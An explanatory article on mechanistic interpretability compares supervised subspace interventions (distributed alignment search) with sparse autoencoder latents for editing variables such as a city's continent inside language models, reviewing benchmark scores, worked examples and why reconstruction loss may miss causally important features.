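# Why supervised subspace interventions outperform unsupervised sparse dictionaries

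## Two ways to change one variable inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Much of this work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. Researchers often try to find where a model holds a particular piece of information, such as the continent a city is in. To confirm that they have found it, they change only that information and check that the output changes to match.

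To change a variable, distributed alignment search (DAS) first learns from labelled examples where the model's internal vectors encode it. The main alternative picks directions from a large dictionary that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned without labels. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the two on variables specified in advance. DAS did best overall, and the SAE directions did no better than the raw coordinates of the model's vectors.

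### Changing the continent and keeping the language

Given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", a competent language model continues with "Europe". Given "People in Paris speak", it continues with "French". Suppose we want an edit inside the model that changes the first answer to "Asia" without changing the second. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset for testing such edits, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. In Llama2-7B, they could separate continent from language, but none of the five supervised methods they tried could separate country from language.

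The edit changes an activation, the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama2-7B, an activation has 4,096 entries, which researchers often call neurons. For city prompts, researchers usually edit the activation at the last token of the city's name, where the model has probably gathered its information about the city.

Researchers specify what the edit should do by writing a small causal model of the task. In Mueller and colleagues' model for cities, the prompt determines four causal variables: the city's country, continent and language, and which of these the prompt asks about. The output, also a causal variable, is the value of that attribute. In this causal model, setting the continent to Asia changes the answer to the first Paris prompt but not the second. Researchers hypothesize that the language model behaves the same way,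 but it may not.

An interchange intervention tests it. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and records the activation. Then they run the model on the base prompt about Paris, replace part of the activation with the same part of the Tokyo activation, and let the model continue. Unlike random noise or a string of zeros, the replacement is a value that the model produces for some input.

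The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such swaps after which the model gives the output that the causal model predicts. Over a set $D$ of base and source pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{model's output after the swap} = \text{causal model's prediction}\big].$$

To score well, a swap must change the target attribute (cause) and leave the others as they were (isolation). Mueller and colleagues balance their city prompts so that half test the target attribute and half test another. This keeps two trivial methods from scoring well. Replacing the whole activation turns Paris into Tokyo altogether, so it tends to succeed on the first half and fail on the second, while doing nothing has the opposite result. The team also drops prompts that the model answers wrongly before any edit, since there is no correct behaviour there to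 explain.

### Distributed alignment search

Swapping individual neurons, the obvious parts of an activation to swap, fails in a tiny network described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The network computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a positive output means true. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons carries a mixture of p and q.

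With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, we can try to switch p to true by swapping the first neuron. The output is about −0.26, which still means false. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first of the resulting coordinates and rotate back, the output is about 0.08, which correctly means true. The network represents p separately, along a direction that is not aligned with any single neuron.

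In a large model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in that paper, learns it:

1. Freeze the language model and the causal model, so that neither changes during the search.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$. Start with $k$ random directions at right angles to one another. All the combinations of these directions make up a subspace of activation space.
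3. Run the model on a base and a source, and replace the base's component inside the subspace with the source's.
4. Let the model continue, and compare its output with the causal model's prediction for that swap.
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that the predicted answer becomes more probable. Repeat with other pairs.

Let the columns of a matrix $Q$ hold the $k$ directions, each of length one. Then $P = QQ^\top$ projects any vector onto the subspace, and with $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source activations the swap is

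$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b).$$

Everything at right angles to the subspace keeps its base value. Current work uses the same edit; *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for instance, defines DAS as the base plus a projected difference. The training objective is

$$\min_Q \sum_{(b,s)} \text{CE}\big(\text{model's output given } h',\; y_{b,s}\big),$$

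where $y_{b,s}$ is the causal model's prediction and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the predicted answer less probability.

The learned subspace depends heavily on which pairs go into that sum. If every training prompt asks for the continent, the objective doesn't penalize a subspace that also carries the language. Huang and colleagues therefore added prompts about the other attributes, with the original answer as the label ("French" stays "French"). This multi-task version of DAS isolated attributes better than the plain one.

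The experimenter also has to choose $k$, the number of dimensions in the subspace. Mueller and colleagues use an eighth of the activation for city attributes, which is 512 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, they use 16. Trying every possible size would take far too long, so *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the size. It trains a soft boundary between the coordinates it swaps and the ones it leaves, and sharpens that boundary as training goes on.

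### Sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE involves no question about continents, or about any other chosen variable. The SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of values $z$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

$$z(h) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(h) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

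ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Latent $j$ has a value $z_j$, which the encoder computes, and a decoder direction $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the decoder adds in proportion to that value. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

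The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes most latent values to zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

The dictionary is usually much wider than the activation. For example, Huang and colleagues trained one with 16,384 latents for Llama2-7B's 4,096-entry activations. Mueller and colleagues used two public collections of dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Researchers hope that sparsity, by making each latent active on only a few inputs, will lead it to represent something recognisable, such as European cities. The loss does not guarantee this, and someone still has to work out what each latent represents after training.

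To make a swap, the experimenter encodes both activations, overwrites a chosen set $J$ of the base's latent values with the source's, and decodes the result. The decoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. The part it leaves out, $h_b - \hat h_b$, is the reconstruction error, and losing it can be enough to make the model perform worse. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, passed rebuilt activations to GPT-2 Small without swapping anything, and the model answered fewer questions about cities correctly with every SAE they tried.

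Mueller and colleagues deal with this by adding the base's reconstruction error back after decoding. The decoder's bias and all the untouched latents then cancel, which leaves

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{j\in J}\big(z_j(h_s) - z_j(h_b)\big)\,d_j.$$

Choosing no latents leaves the activation unchanged, as it should. But the repair also leaves any continent information in the reconstruction error as it was for Paris, whichever latents one chooses.

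### Both swaps with small numbers

Imagine a model whose activations have only three entries. Let Paris give $h_b = (2, 1, 3)$ and Tokyo $h_s = (9, 2, 1)$. Suppose that later layers read the continent from the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the language from the perpendicular direction $v = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$. Multiplying entry by entry and adding the results gives Paris a continent value of 2 and a language value of 1, and Tokyo values of 7 and 6. We want an edit that changes Paris's continent value to 7 and leaves its language value at 1.

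Say that DAS with $k = 1$ has found $u$. The difference $h_s - h_b$ is $(7, 1, -2)$, and its component along $u$ is $0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 1 = 5$. So

$$h' = (2, 1, 3) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 5, 3).$$

The continent value is now 7, the language value is still 1, and the third entry has not moved.

For the other method, take an SAE with four latents and no biases:

| Latent | Decoder direction | Value for Paris | Value for Tokyo |
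|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (European cities) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (Asian cities) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| 3 (any city) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 4 (Japanese) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 5 |

The decoder rebuilds Paris as $(1, 0, 3)$, so the reconstruction error is $(1, 1, 0)$. To change the continent, the natural choice is to swap latents 1 and 2:

$$h' = (2, 1, 3) + (0 - 1)(1, 0, 0) + (5 - 0)(0.8, 0.6, 0) = (5, 4, 3).$$

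The continent value has risen from 2 to 6.2, short of the 7 we wanted, and the language value has drifted from 1 to 1.6. Without the base's error, the result would have been $(4, 3, 3)$, with a continent value of only 4.8. Whether 6.2 is enough to produce "Asia" depends on the rest of the network.

None of the sixteen possible selections of the four latents gives $(5, 5, 3)$, though the pair above comes nearest. The dictionary in this example was chosen to just miss. If latent 2 pointed along $u$ and kept the same values, swapping it alone would give exactly the DAS result. Chaudhary and Geiger make the same point about GPT-2 small. DAS had found separate subspaces there for a city's country and its continent, so an SAE whose latents spanned those subspaces could have matched it.

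### Where labels enter the SAE test

Choosing latents by eye is feasible when there are four but not when there are 16,384, so the usual solution is desiderata-based masking (DBM), which learns an on-off switch for each unit. The "desiderata" come from Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, applied the idea to whole components of LLaMA-13B to find those that copy a variable's value into a sum, so that the model can work out x + y when the prompt gives x and y.

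Each of their training examples consists of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and the output the swap should produce. In some examples the answer should change, because the alternate prompt has a different value for the variable. In others it should stay the same, because only the operation differs, such as plus instead of minus. A mask trained on the first kind alone changed the answer as intended in 93% of held-out addition and subtraction problems, but preserved it in only 11% of the cases where it should have stayed the same. Training on both kinds produced a mask that used only ten of 1,640 components and changed the answer correctly in 84% of cases and preserved it in 82%. DBM therefore needs the second kind of example, which teaches isolation, as much as DAS does.

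Applied to an SAE, DBM gives each latent a trainable number $m_j$ and sets the latent's value to

$$z'_j = \big(1 - \sigma(m_j/T)\big)\,z_j(h_b) + \sigma(m_j/T)\,z_j(h_s),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Early in training every latent is a blend of base and source. The temperature $T$ then falls, in Mueller and colleagues' runs from 1 towards 0.01, until each latent takes practically all of its value from one side or the other. The loss is again the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the causal model's prediction. Mueller and colleagues run the same procedure on plain neurons and on principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), which gives the SAE something to beat.

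The usual SAE test is partly supervised, because it uses labels to choose among latents that the SAE learned without labels. The phrase "supervised versus unsupervised" tends to hide this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical account of these methods, distinguishes learning a set of features from matching those features to causal variables. DAS does both at once, whereas an SAE only learns the features and DBM then matches them to variables.

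Older comparisons used a weaker method to choose SAE latents. Huang and colleagues selected them with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute from the latent values. Such a classifier can favour a latent that correlates with the continent but has no effect on the answer. DBM avoids this problem by scoring latents on the effect of swapping them. Comparisons of DAS and the SAE can now use the same prompts, target answers and kind of loss for both.

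*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama adds numbers, classifies both DAS directions and SAE latents as linear features, each with a value that comes from projecting the activation onto a line. The methods differ in how much they can adjust. For a city attribute in Llama-3.1 8B, DAS tunes 512 directions of 4,096 numbers each, about two million numbers in all. DBM tunes one switch per latent and leaves the directions fixed. DAS's greater freedom may explain some of its lead.

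## How large the gap is and where it disappears

In MIB, masked SAE latents trail DAS by 8 to 26 points of interchange intervention accuracy, averaged over layers, in eleven of twelve comparisons on cities, addition and simple multiple-choice questions. The exception is the carry digit when Gemma-2 adds two numbers, where the latents lead by one point and no method averages above 33%. At each method's best layer, the gap also shrinks to 7 points in Gemma-2 and 1 point in Llama-3.1 for the letter that a model is about to give as its answer to a multiple-choice question.

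### How the benchmark compares methods

The causal variable track of MIB uses three of RAVEL's city attributes (continent, country and language) and four other tasks. In the other four, models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", add and subtract two-digit numbers, answer four-option questions about the colour of an object, and answer four-option questions about grade-school science. The track covers Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, and tests each model only on tasks where it gets at least 75% of the answers right.

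The colour questions have the most revealing variables. A typical prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour the box is, and lists four colours under the letters A to D, with brown last. The causal model first finds the position of the correct option (fourth), then looks up the letter at that position (D). Suppose the correct option in a source prompt is second, and the options are labelled P, Q, R and S. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base prompt, while swapping in the source's answer letter should make it answer Q.

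An entry to the track consists of a featurizer, which maps an activation to a new set of coordinates and back, and a list of the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable. For DAS the featurizer is a rotation, for an SAE it is the encoder and decoder, and for plain neurons it leaves the activation unchanged. The benchmark runs the same interchange interventions on every entry. As a baseline, it also swaps the full vector without selecting any coordinates.

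According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), the benchmark takes the best of a few fixed token positions at each layer. The main score is the mean over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The two can differ a lot because a model doesn't hold a variable in usable form at every depth. In Llama2-7B, for example, Huang and colleagues found that the isolation score of the best country subspace rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A high mean requires a method to work across many depths, so a researcher who wants one good edit will care more about the best layer's score.

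### The scores

Mueller and colleagues published the baseline scores, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reprinted most of them beside newer entries. For Gemma-2 2B, in percent:

| Method | Continent | Country | Answer's position | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) |
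| Masked principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) |
| Masked SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) |
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) |

The results for Llama-3.1 8B are similar. DAS averages 75 on the continent and 77 on the position, while masked latents average 64 and 58. There are no SAE scores for Qwen-2.5, which neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope covers.

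On a city attribute, doing nothing scores about 50 on the balanced prompts. The SAE latents do somewhat better than that on the continent and practically no better on the country, where even DAS averages only 57. The gap is smaller on the country because all the methods do badly there. The model itself probably doesn't keep the country separate from the other attributes.

The comparison with neurons is more damaging to SAEs than the comparison with DAS. Averaged over layers, masked neurons beat masked latents in all twelve comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. At the best layer, latents lead in three of the twelve, all in Gemma-2 and all by one point. The same masking procedure selected both kinds of unit using the same labels, so either neurons are better units for intervening on these variables, or a good selection is harder to find among latents because there are many more to choose from.

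The gap between SAE latents and neurons depends on the variable. For the continent in Gemma-2, masked neurons score 9 points below DAS, and the latents score only 2 points below the neurons. For the position, neurons score 14 points below DAS, and the latents score another 12 below that. An explanation of the gap has to account for why the SAE's learned directions do no better than the model's raw coordinates on cities, and clearly worse on an abstract variable such as position.

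For position, swapping the whole activation scores 77 at its best layer in Gemma-2, while swapping a selection of latents scores 65. In Llama-3.1 the figures are 68 and 65. A mask that selects every neuron is equivalent to swapping the whole activation, but one that selects every latent isn't, because the base's reconstruction error stays in place. That error may explain the lower latent scores, or the mask may be a poor selection of latents.

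For the answer letter, swapping the full vector scores 100 at the best layer in both models. This layer is presumably late in the network, where the last token's activation is mostly about what to output next. Nothing else in the activation has to be preserved, so a method can score well there without isolating the letter. SAE latents reach 90 in Gemma-2 and 99 in Llama-3.1 at the best layer. Over all layers, where the swap more often has to be selective, they average 73 and 80, compared with 95 and 94 for DAS. The near-tie at the best layer is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary represents the letter well.

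### The earlier studies

The same ranking had appeared in 2024, in studies that were harder on the SAE. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues scored cause and isolation as separate shares of swaps, the second averaged over all the non-target attributes. The overall score for a target attribute $A$ is

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big].$$

The loss for multi-task DAS follows the same division. With $n$ attributes in all,

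$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*),$$

where each term is again a cross-entropy. Plain DAS, in their terminology, uses the first term alone.

They tested Llama2-7B in two ways, once on entities that the methods had not seen in training and once on new prompt templates:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
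| Full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would have scored about 50 here as well, with perfect isolation and no cause. The SAE's score was close to that, and its edits did almost as little. When the target was a city's language, swapping the SAE's latents changed the language in 5% of cases with new cities and left the other attributes alone in 92%. Over all city attributes, plain DAS changed the target 73% of the time but preserved the others only 51% of the time. Adding the multi-task loss raised isolation to 90% but lowered cause by 16 points.

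The SAE in that study was trained on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, and a linear classifier chose its latents. A better dictionary and a better selection method might both have improved its results.

Chaudhary and Geiger removed the first handicap and avoided the second by using SAEs that other groups had released for GPT-2 Small. For each set of units, they trained a mask to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 Small performs poorly on geography, so they put five worked examples in each prompt. They kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model identified correctly. This left 40 cities, or 1,600 pairs for each target.

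Their four SAEs differ mainly in training. Joseph Bloom's has the standard loss, and OpenAI's keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values. Apollo Research trained the other two end to end, which means that the loss also penalizes any change in the language model's output probabilities when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. One of these has a further penalty for changes in later layers. The disentangle scores, with the country as target before the slash and the continent after it, were:

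| Units | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Apollo, end to end | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 |
| Apollo, end to end with later layers | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 |

The OpenAI SAE scores about the same as neurons, but a method may be able to reach that score, around 70, without separating the two attributes at all. At layer 1, the country mask swapped 89% of the neurons and the continent mask only 12%, which is close to swapping everything for country and nothing for continent. Either policy almost always gets the country right, and gets the continent right whenever the two cities share one. The accuracies fit this reading, at 96% and 97% on the country and 46% and 48% on the continent. DAS scored in the middle nineties, so it clearly did separate the attributes.

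The remaining SAEs scored below even that level, probably in large part because of reconstruction damage. With the Bloom SAE at layer 1, GPT-2 kept the right country in only 52% of the swaps that were meant to leave it unchanged. Passing the activation through the SAE without any swap left the model with 47% of its knowledge on the same prompts. MIB removes this damage by adding the reconstruction error back after decoding. SAEs still didn't beat neurons there, which makes the later result more informative.

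End-to-end training gave mixed results. At layer 5, the two Apollo SAEs had a mean squared error of about 2,400 on the country prompts, against 644 for OpenAI's and 937 for Bloom's. Yet the model kept 83% or 84% of its city knowledge with them, compared with 88% with OpenAI's and 77% with Bloom's. Relative to their error, they preserved more of what the model uses, but they separated country from continent worse than any other units at that layer. At layer 1, the model apparently kept only 1% of its city knowledge with the version that had the extra penalty, which is hard to reconcile with that version's 86% country accuracy in the swap test. The study can't establish whether training on the model's behaviour helps, because it covers only two such SAEs and one small model, and this anomaly is large.

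### Results since MIB

MIB has a public leaderboard, and the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop organised a shared task around the benchmark. Arad and colleagues report that one team entered the causal variable track, submitting two non-linear extensions of DAS and no SAE. The SAE rows in their results are the original baselines.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports a new SAE measurement from a comparison of several methods on the colour questions with Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over position and answer letter, masked SAE latents scored 75.6% and masked principal components scored 85.7%. This 10.1-point gap is close to the 11.0 points that a separate group found in MIB, where the best-layer scores for the same two variables average 77.5% and 88.5%.

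The paper's own method, PLOT, comes within 3.5 points of full DAS without gradient descent. It reached 86.1% using blocks of principal components. PLOT records how each candidate swap changes the model's output probabilities, and how changing each variable in the causal model changes the correct output. It then pairs swaps with variables by optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. Finally, it uses a separate set of labelled pairs to choose how many of the best-matched swaps to combine and how strongly to apply them.

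Principal components, like SAE latents, are computed from the activations alone. PLOT uses labels only to choose among the components. So on this task, in this model, directions learned without labels and selected afterwards can get close to DAS. The lack of labels during training therefore can't be the whole reason that SAE latents fall 14 points short.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give a second reason to doubt it. Their unsupervised method divides activations into regions and gives each region its own small subspace. With MIB's masking procedure, it outperformed SAE latents on the city and multiple-choice variables, and it beat masked neurons on five of eight. They took the SAE and DAS scores from MIB without rerunning those methods, so small differences between their numbers and the older ones don't mean much.

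Newer SAEs have not clearly narrowed the gap either. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty against splitting and absorption to a recent SAE design, and finds less of both. But on RAVEL's cause and isolation test, the SAE scored about the same with the penalty as without it. That comparison is between SAEs, so it doesn't measure the remaining gap to DAS.

### How far the scores can be trusted

A difference of one or two points in the MIB table could easily be noise. Mueller and colleagues ran each method with a single random seed. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* also uses one seed, except at one site, where it runs its own method three times for the answer's position in Gemma-2 and finds a spread of ±0.9 points. A single evaluation pair there changes the score by 0.8 points. The latents' one-point wins over neurons are within that range, and the two-point loss on the continent is roughly within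 it. The 26-point gap between DAS and the latents on position is far outside it.

Hyperparameter choices are a bigger concern than random seeds. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively over hyperparameters for any method. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues tried DAS subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, and the larger ones usually scored better. In the newer run on colour questions, full DAS reached just under 90%, whereas MIB's best layers average 95% for the same variables. The set-ups differ in several ways, but one should allow for a difference of about five points when comparing implementations.

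Mask training is also imperfect. For the answer letter in Qwen-2.5, masked neurons score 94 at their best layer, while the full vector scores 99. A mask that selected every neuron would also have scored 99, so training missed a better mask. The small training set of 110 prompts probably contributed. If training can miss a better mask over Qwen's 896 neurons, it can surely do so over a dictionary with many thousands of latents, which may explain some of the SAE's deficit.

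MIB used the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries as released, so its scores don't show how much the results would change with a different width, sparsity level or training objective.

DAS trains on almost exactly what the benchmark measures and, unlike the masks, can adjust its directions to raise the score. Chaudhary and Geiger therefore call it a "skyline", an upper reference point for general-purpose dictionaries rather than a direct competitor. A DAS score of 93 on the position shows that some subspace works at that layer for those prompts, but the score alone can't show whether the model relies on that subspace in its ordinary computation.

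## The case that reconstruction loss misses what the model uses

An SAE's loss, unlike DAS's, has no term for how later layers use an activation. According to this explanation, the SAE uses its few active latents to reconstruct whatever is large and common in the activations. The dictionary can then omit a small or rare variable even if the model's answer depends on it, in which case no choice of latents will swap that variable.

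### How size decides what an SAE keeps

Suppose that an activation is a sum of features at right angles to one another, $h = \sum_i a_i f_i$, where each direction $f_i$ has length one and $a_i$ is the feature's size. Suppose also that the dictionary already contains every $f_i$ as a decoder direction. Some SAE designs, including the one behind Gemma Scope, charge a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. The loss for this activation is then

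$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0 = \sum_i \Big[(a_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}(z_i \neq 0)\Big],$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents. Each feature has its own term, so we can take them one at a time. Leaving the latent at zero costs $a_i^2$. Setting it to $a_i$ removes that error and costs $\lambda$. Coding the feature therefore lowers the loss if $a_i^2 > \lambda$ and raises it if $a_i^2 < \lambda$.

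Suppose later layers read the feature with strength $g_i$, so that it shifts the model's score for some answer by $g_i a_i$. The loss doesn't depend on $g_i$, so a feature just under the threshold drops out however large $g_i$ is. The other common designs also select features by size, regardless of $g_i$. With the standard penalty on the sum of latent values, the best value is $a_i - \lambda/2$, and features smaller than $\lambda/2$ drop out. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents keeps the largest features.

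Frequency also matters because a dictionary has a limited number of latents. If a feature has size $a_i$ on a share $p_i$ of tokens and is absent from the rest, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by $p_i(a_i^2 - \lambda)$. A feature that occurs a tenth as often must therefore lower the loss ten times as much at each occurrence to give the same average reduction. Features in real models overlap, so the threshold is approximate, but the loss still doesn't depend on $g_i$.

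Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the activation for a multiple-choice question contains three features. One represents the object the question is about and has size 5, and another represents the question's format and has size 3. The third represents the position of the correct option and has size 0.8 when the second option is correct and 0 when the first is. Coding the object reduces the squared error by 25 and coding the format reduces it by 9, and each adds 1 to the sparsity penalty. Coding the position would reduce the error by only 0.64 and also add 1 to the penalty, so the SAE leaves it out. When the second option is correct, the SAE still accounts for 34 of the activation's squared length of 34.64, or 98%.

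Let the model's preference for answer B over answer A be $10c - 4$, where $c$ is the value of the position feature. The preference is −4 when the first option is correct ($c = 0$) and +4 when the second is ($c = 0.8$). DAS can change the answer from A to B by raising $c$ from 0 to 0.8 along a single direction. The SAE can't, because its latents encode only the object and the format. The position feature is left in the reconstruction error, which MIB's procedure restores from the base input, so $c$ stays at 0 and the model answers A whichever latents the mask selects.

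Real models may not store decisive variables this faintly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trains a toy model to fit 32 features into eight dimensions, with a loss that multiplies each feature's squared error by an importance weight. All the features are equally frequent and have the same range of sizes. The model drops the ten least important and represents the other 22 well. An SAE's loss has no importance weights, but an SAE that selected features only by their size in the toy model's activations would also ignore the ten dropped features, because the activations contain almost nothing of them. If language models also give more activation space to what they use, size is a fair guide to importance, and small decisive variables are exceptions.

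### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these, with sizes that varied moderately around one. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the dictionary's size and sparsity matched the data.

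In one setting, every feature had a 0.625% probability of being active. In the other, the probabilities had a long tail, as latent frequencies do in practice. The most common features were active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million.

In the long-tailed setting, the reconstructions from all four SAEs explained about 71% of the activations' variance. Yet three of the SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, judging by the similarity between each feature and its closest decoder direction. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, recovered 43%.

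The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%, so an SAE that never learns the rarer half loses almost nothing in reconstruction. TopK found about five times as many features as the others, but its reconstruction score, measured by explained variance, was no higher.

The results in the equal-probability setting are harder to explain by size or frequency, because no feature has an advantage there. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none and explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents per batch of activations rather than per activation, found a close match for three of the 3,200 features. Evidently, very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. TopK's success shows that minimizing reconstruction error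 can recover the true features if the sparsity constraint is strict enough.

That success may not carry over to language models. On activations from Gemma-2 2B, TopK SAEs with some weights frozen at random values scored close to fully trained ones. The same was true of the other SAE designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simple setup. Their artificial features are also independent of one another, unlike real features.

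*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test with 16,384 features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, in 768 dimensions. It showed that better reconstruction can come with worse feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs, in which progressively larger parts of the dictionary must each rebuild the activation alone, had poor reconstruction but the best latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, improved reconstruction by fitting the interference between overlapping features rather than learning the features themselves.

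Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four SAEs on the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka had the worst recovery. In their results, designs with better reconstruction mostly had better recovery too. The two groups' training settings differ, so the ranking of designs is unsettled. A high reconstruction score is at best a weak sign that an SAE has found the right features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise warns, based on tests on real models, that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

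### Causally active latents in wider dictionaries

If an SAE chooses features without regard to their effects, many of the latents in a larger dictionary should have little influence on the output. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested this with seven dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. They counted a latent as firing if it was active more than once in 10,000 tokens. They approximated the effect of removing each latent by multiplying its value by the gradient of a measure of change in the model's output. They averaged the result over 200 passages of general text and counted a latent as causally active if it passed a fixed threshold, set so that 2% of the smallest dictionary would pass.

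| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Firing latents | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Causally active latents | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

In the largest dictionary, only about one in 175 firing latents was causally active. In three of four SAE designs, rarely active latents were more likely to be causally active than common ones, although the loss favours common ones. The fourth, TopK, showed the opposite pattern.

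However, the 4.35-fold growth depends heavily on the threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of causally active latents grows 21-fold, faster than the number of firing latents. It grows 12-fold at 0.3 times the original threshold, and 3.1- to 4.4-fold at the original threshold and higher ones. The result therefore did not meet the study's pre-registered criterion, which required growth of less than 10-fold at four of five thresholds. An appendix reports 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold figure.

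Sparsity also affects the count of causally active latents. The seven dictionaries all have about the same average number of active latents. In another series, where that average increases with width, the count of causally active latents rises from 328 to 28,801. Splitting could distort the count downwards, because if a wider dictionary divides one influential latent into two, each half may miss the threshold. Sarkar and Deka suspect that this is why the count initially falls, to 171 at 65,536 latents.

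General text is also a poor place to look for variables that matter in a specific task. As a check, Sarkar and Deka took 56 latents from the small model Pythia-70M that earlier research had linked to subject-verb agreement. On agreement prompts, 55 of the 56 ranked in the top 5% by influence, but on general text the method recovered only 4% of them. A latent for a city's continent could easily look inert on general text too. The study is therefore weak evidence that wide dictionaries consist mostly of latents the model doesn't use.

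### What the reconstruction error contains

A variable that the SAE doesn't encode is most likely in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two collections that MIB uses. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation, and it accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. They infer that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces. This matters for the comparison with DAS, which can place its subspace anywhere in the activation, including the parts that the SAE leaves out.

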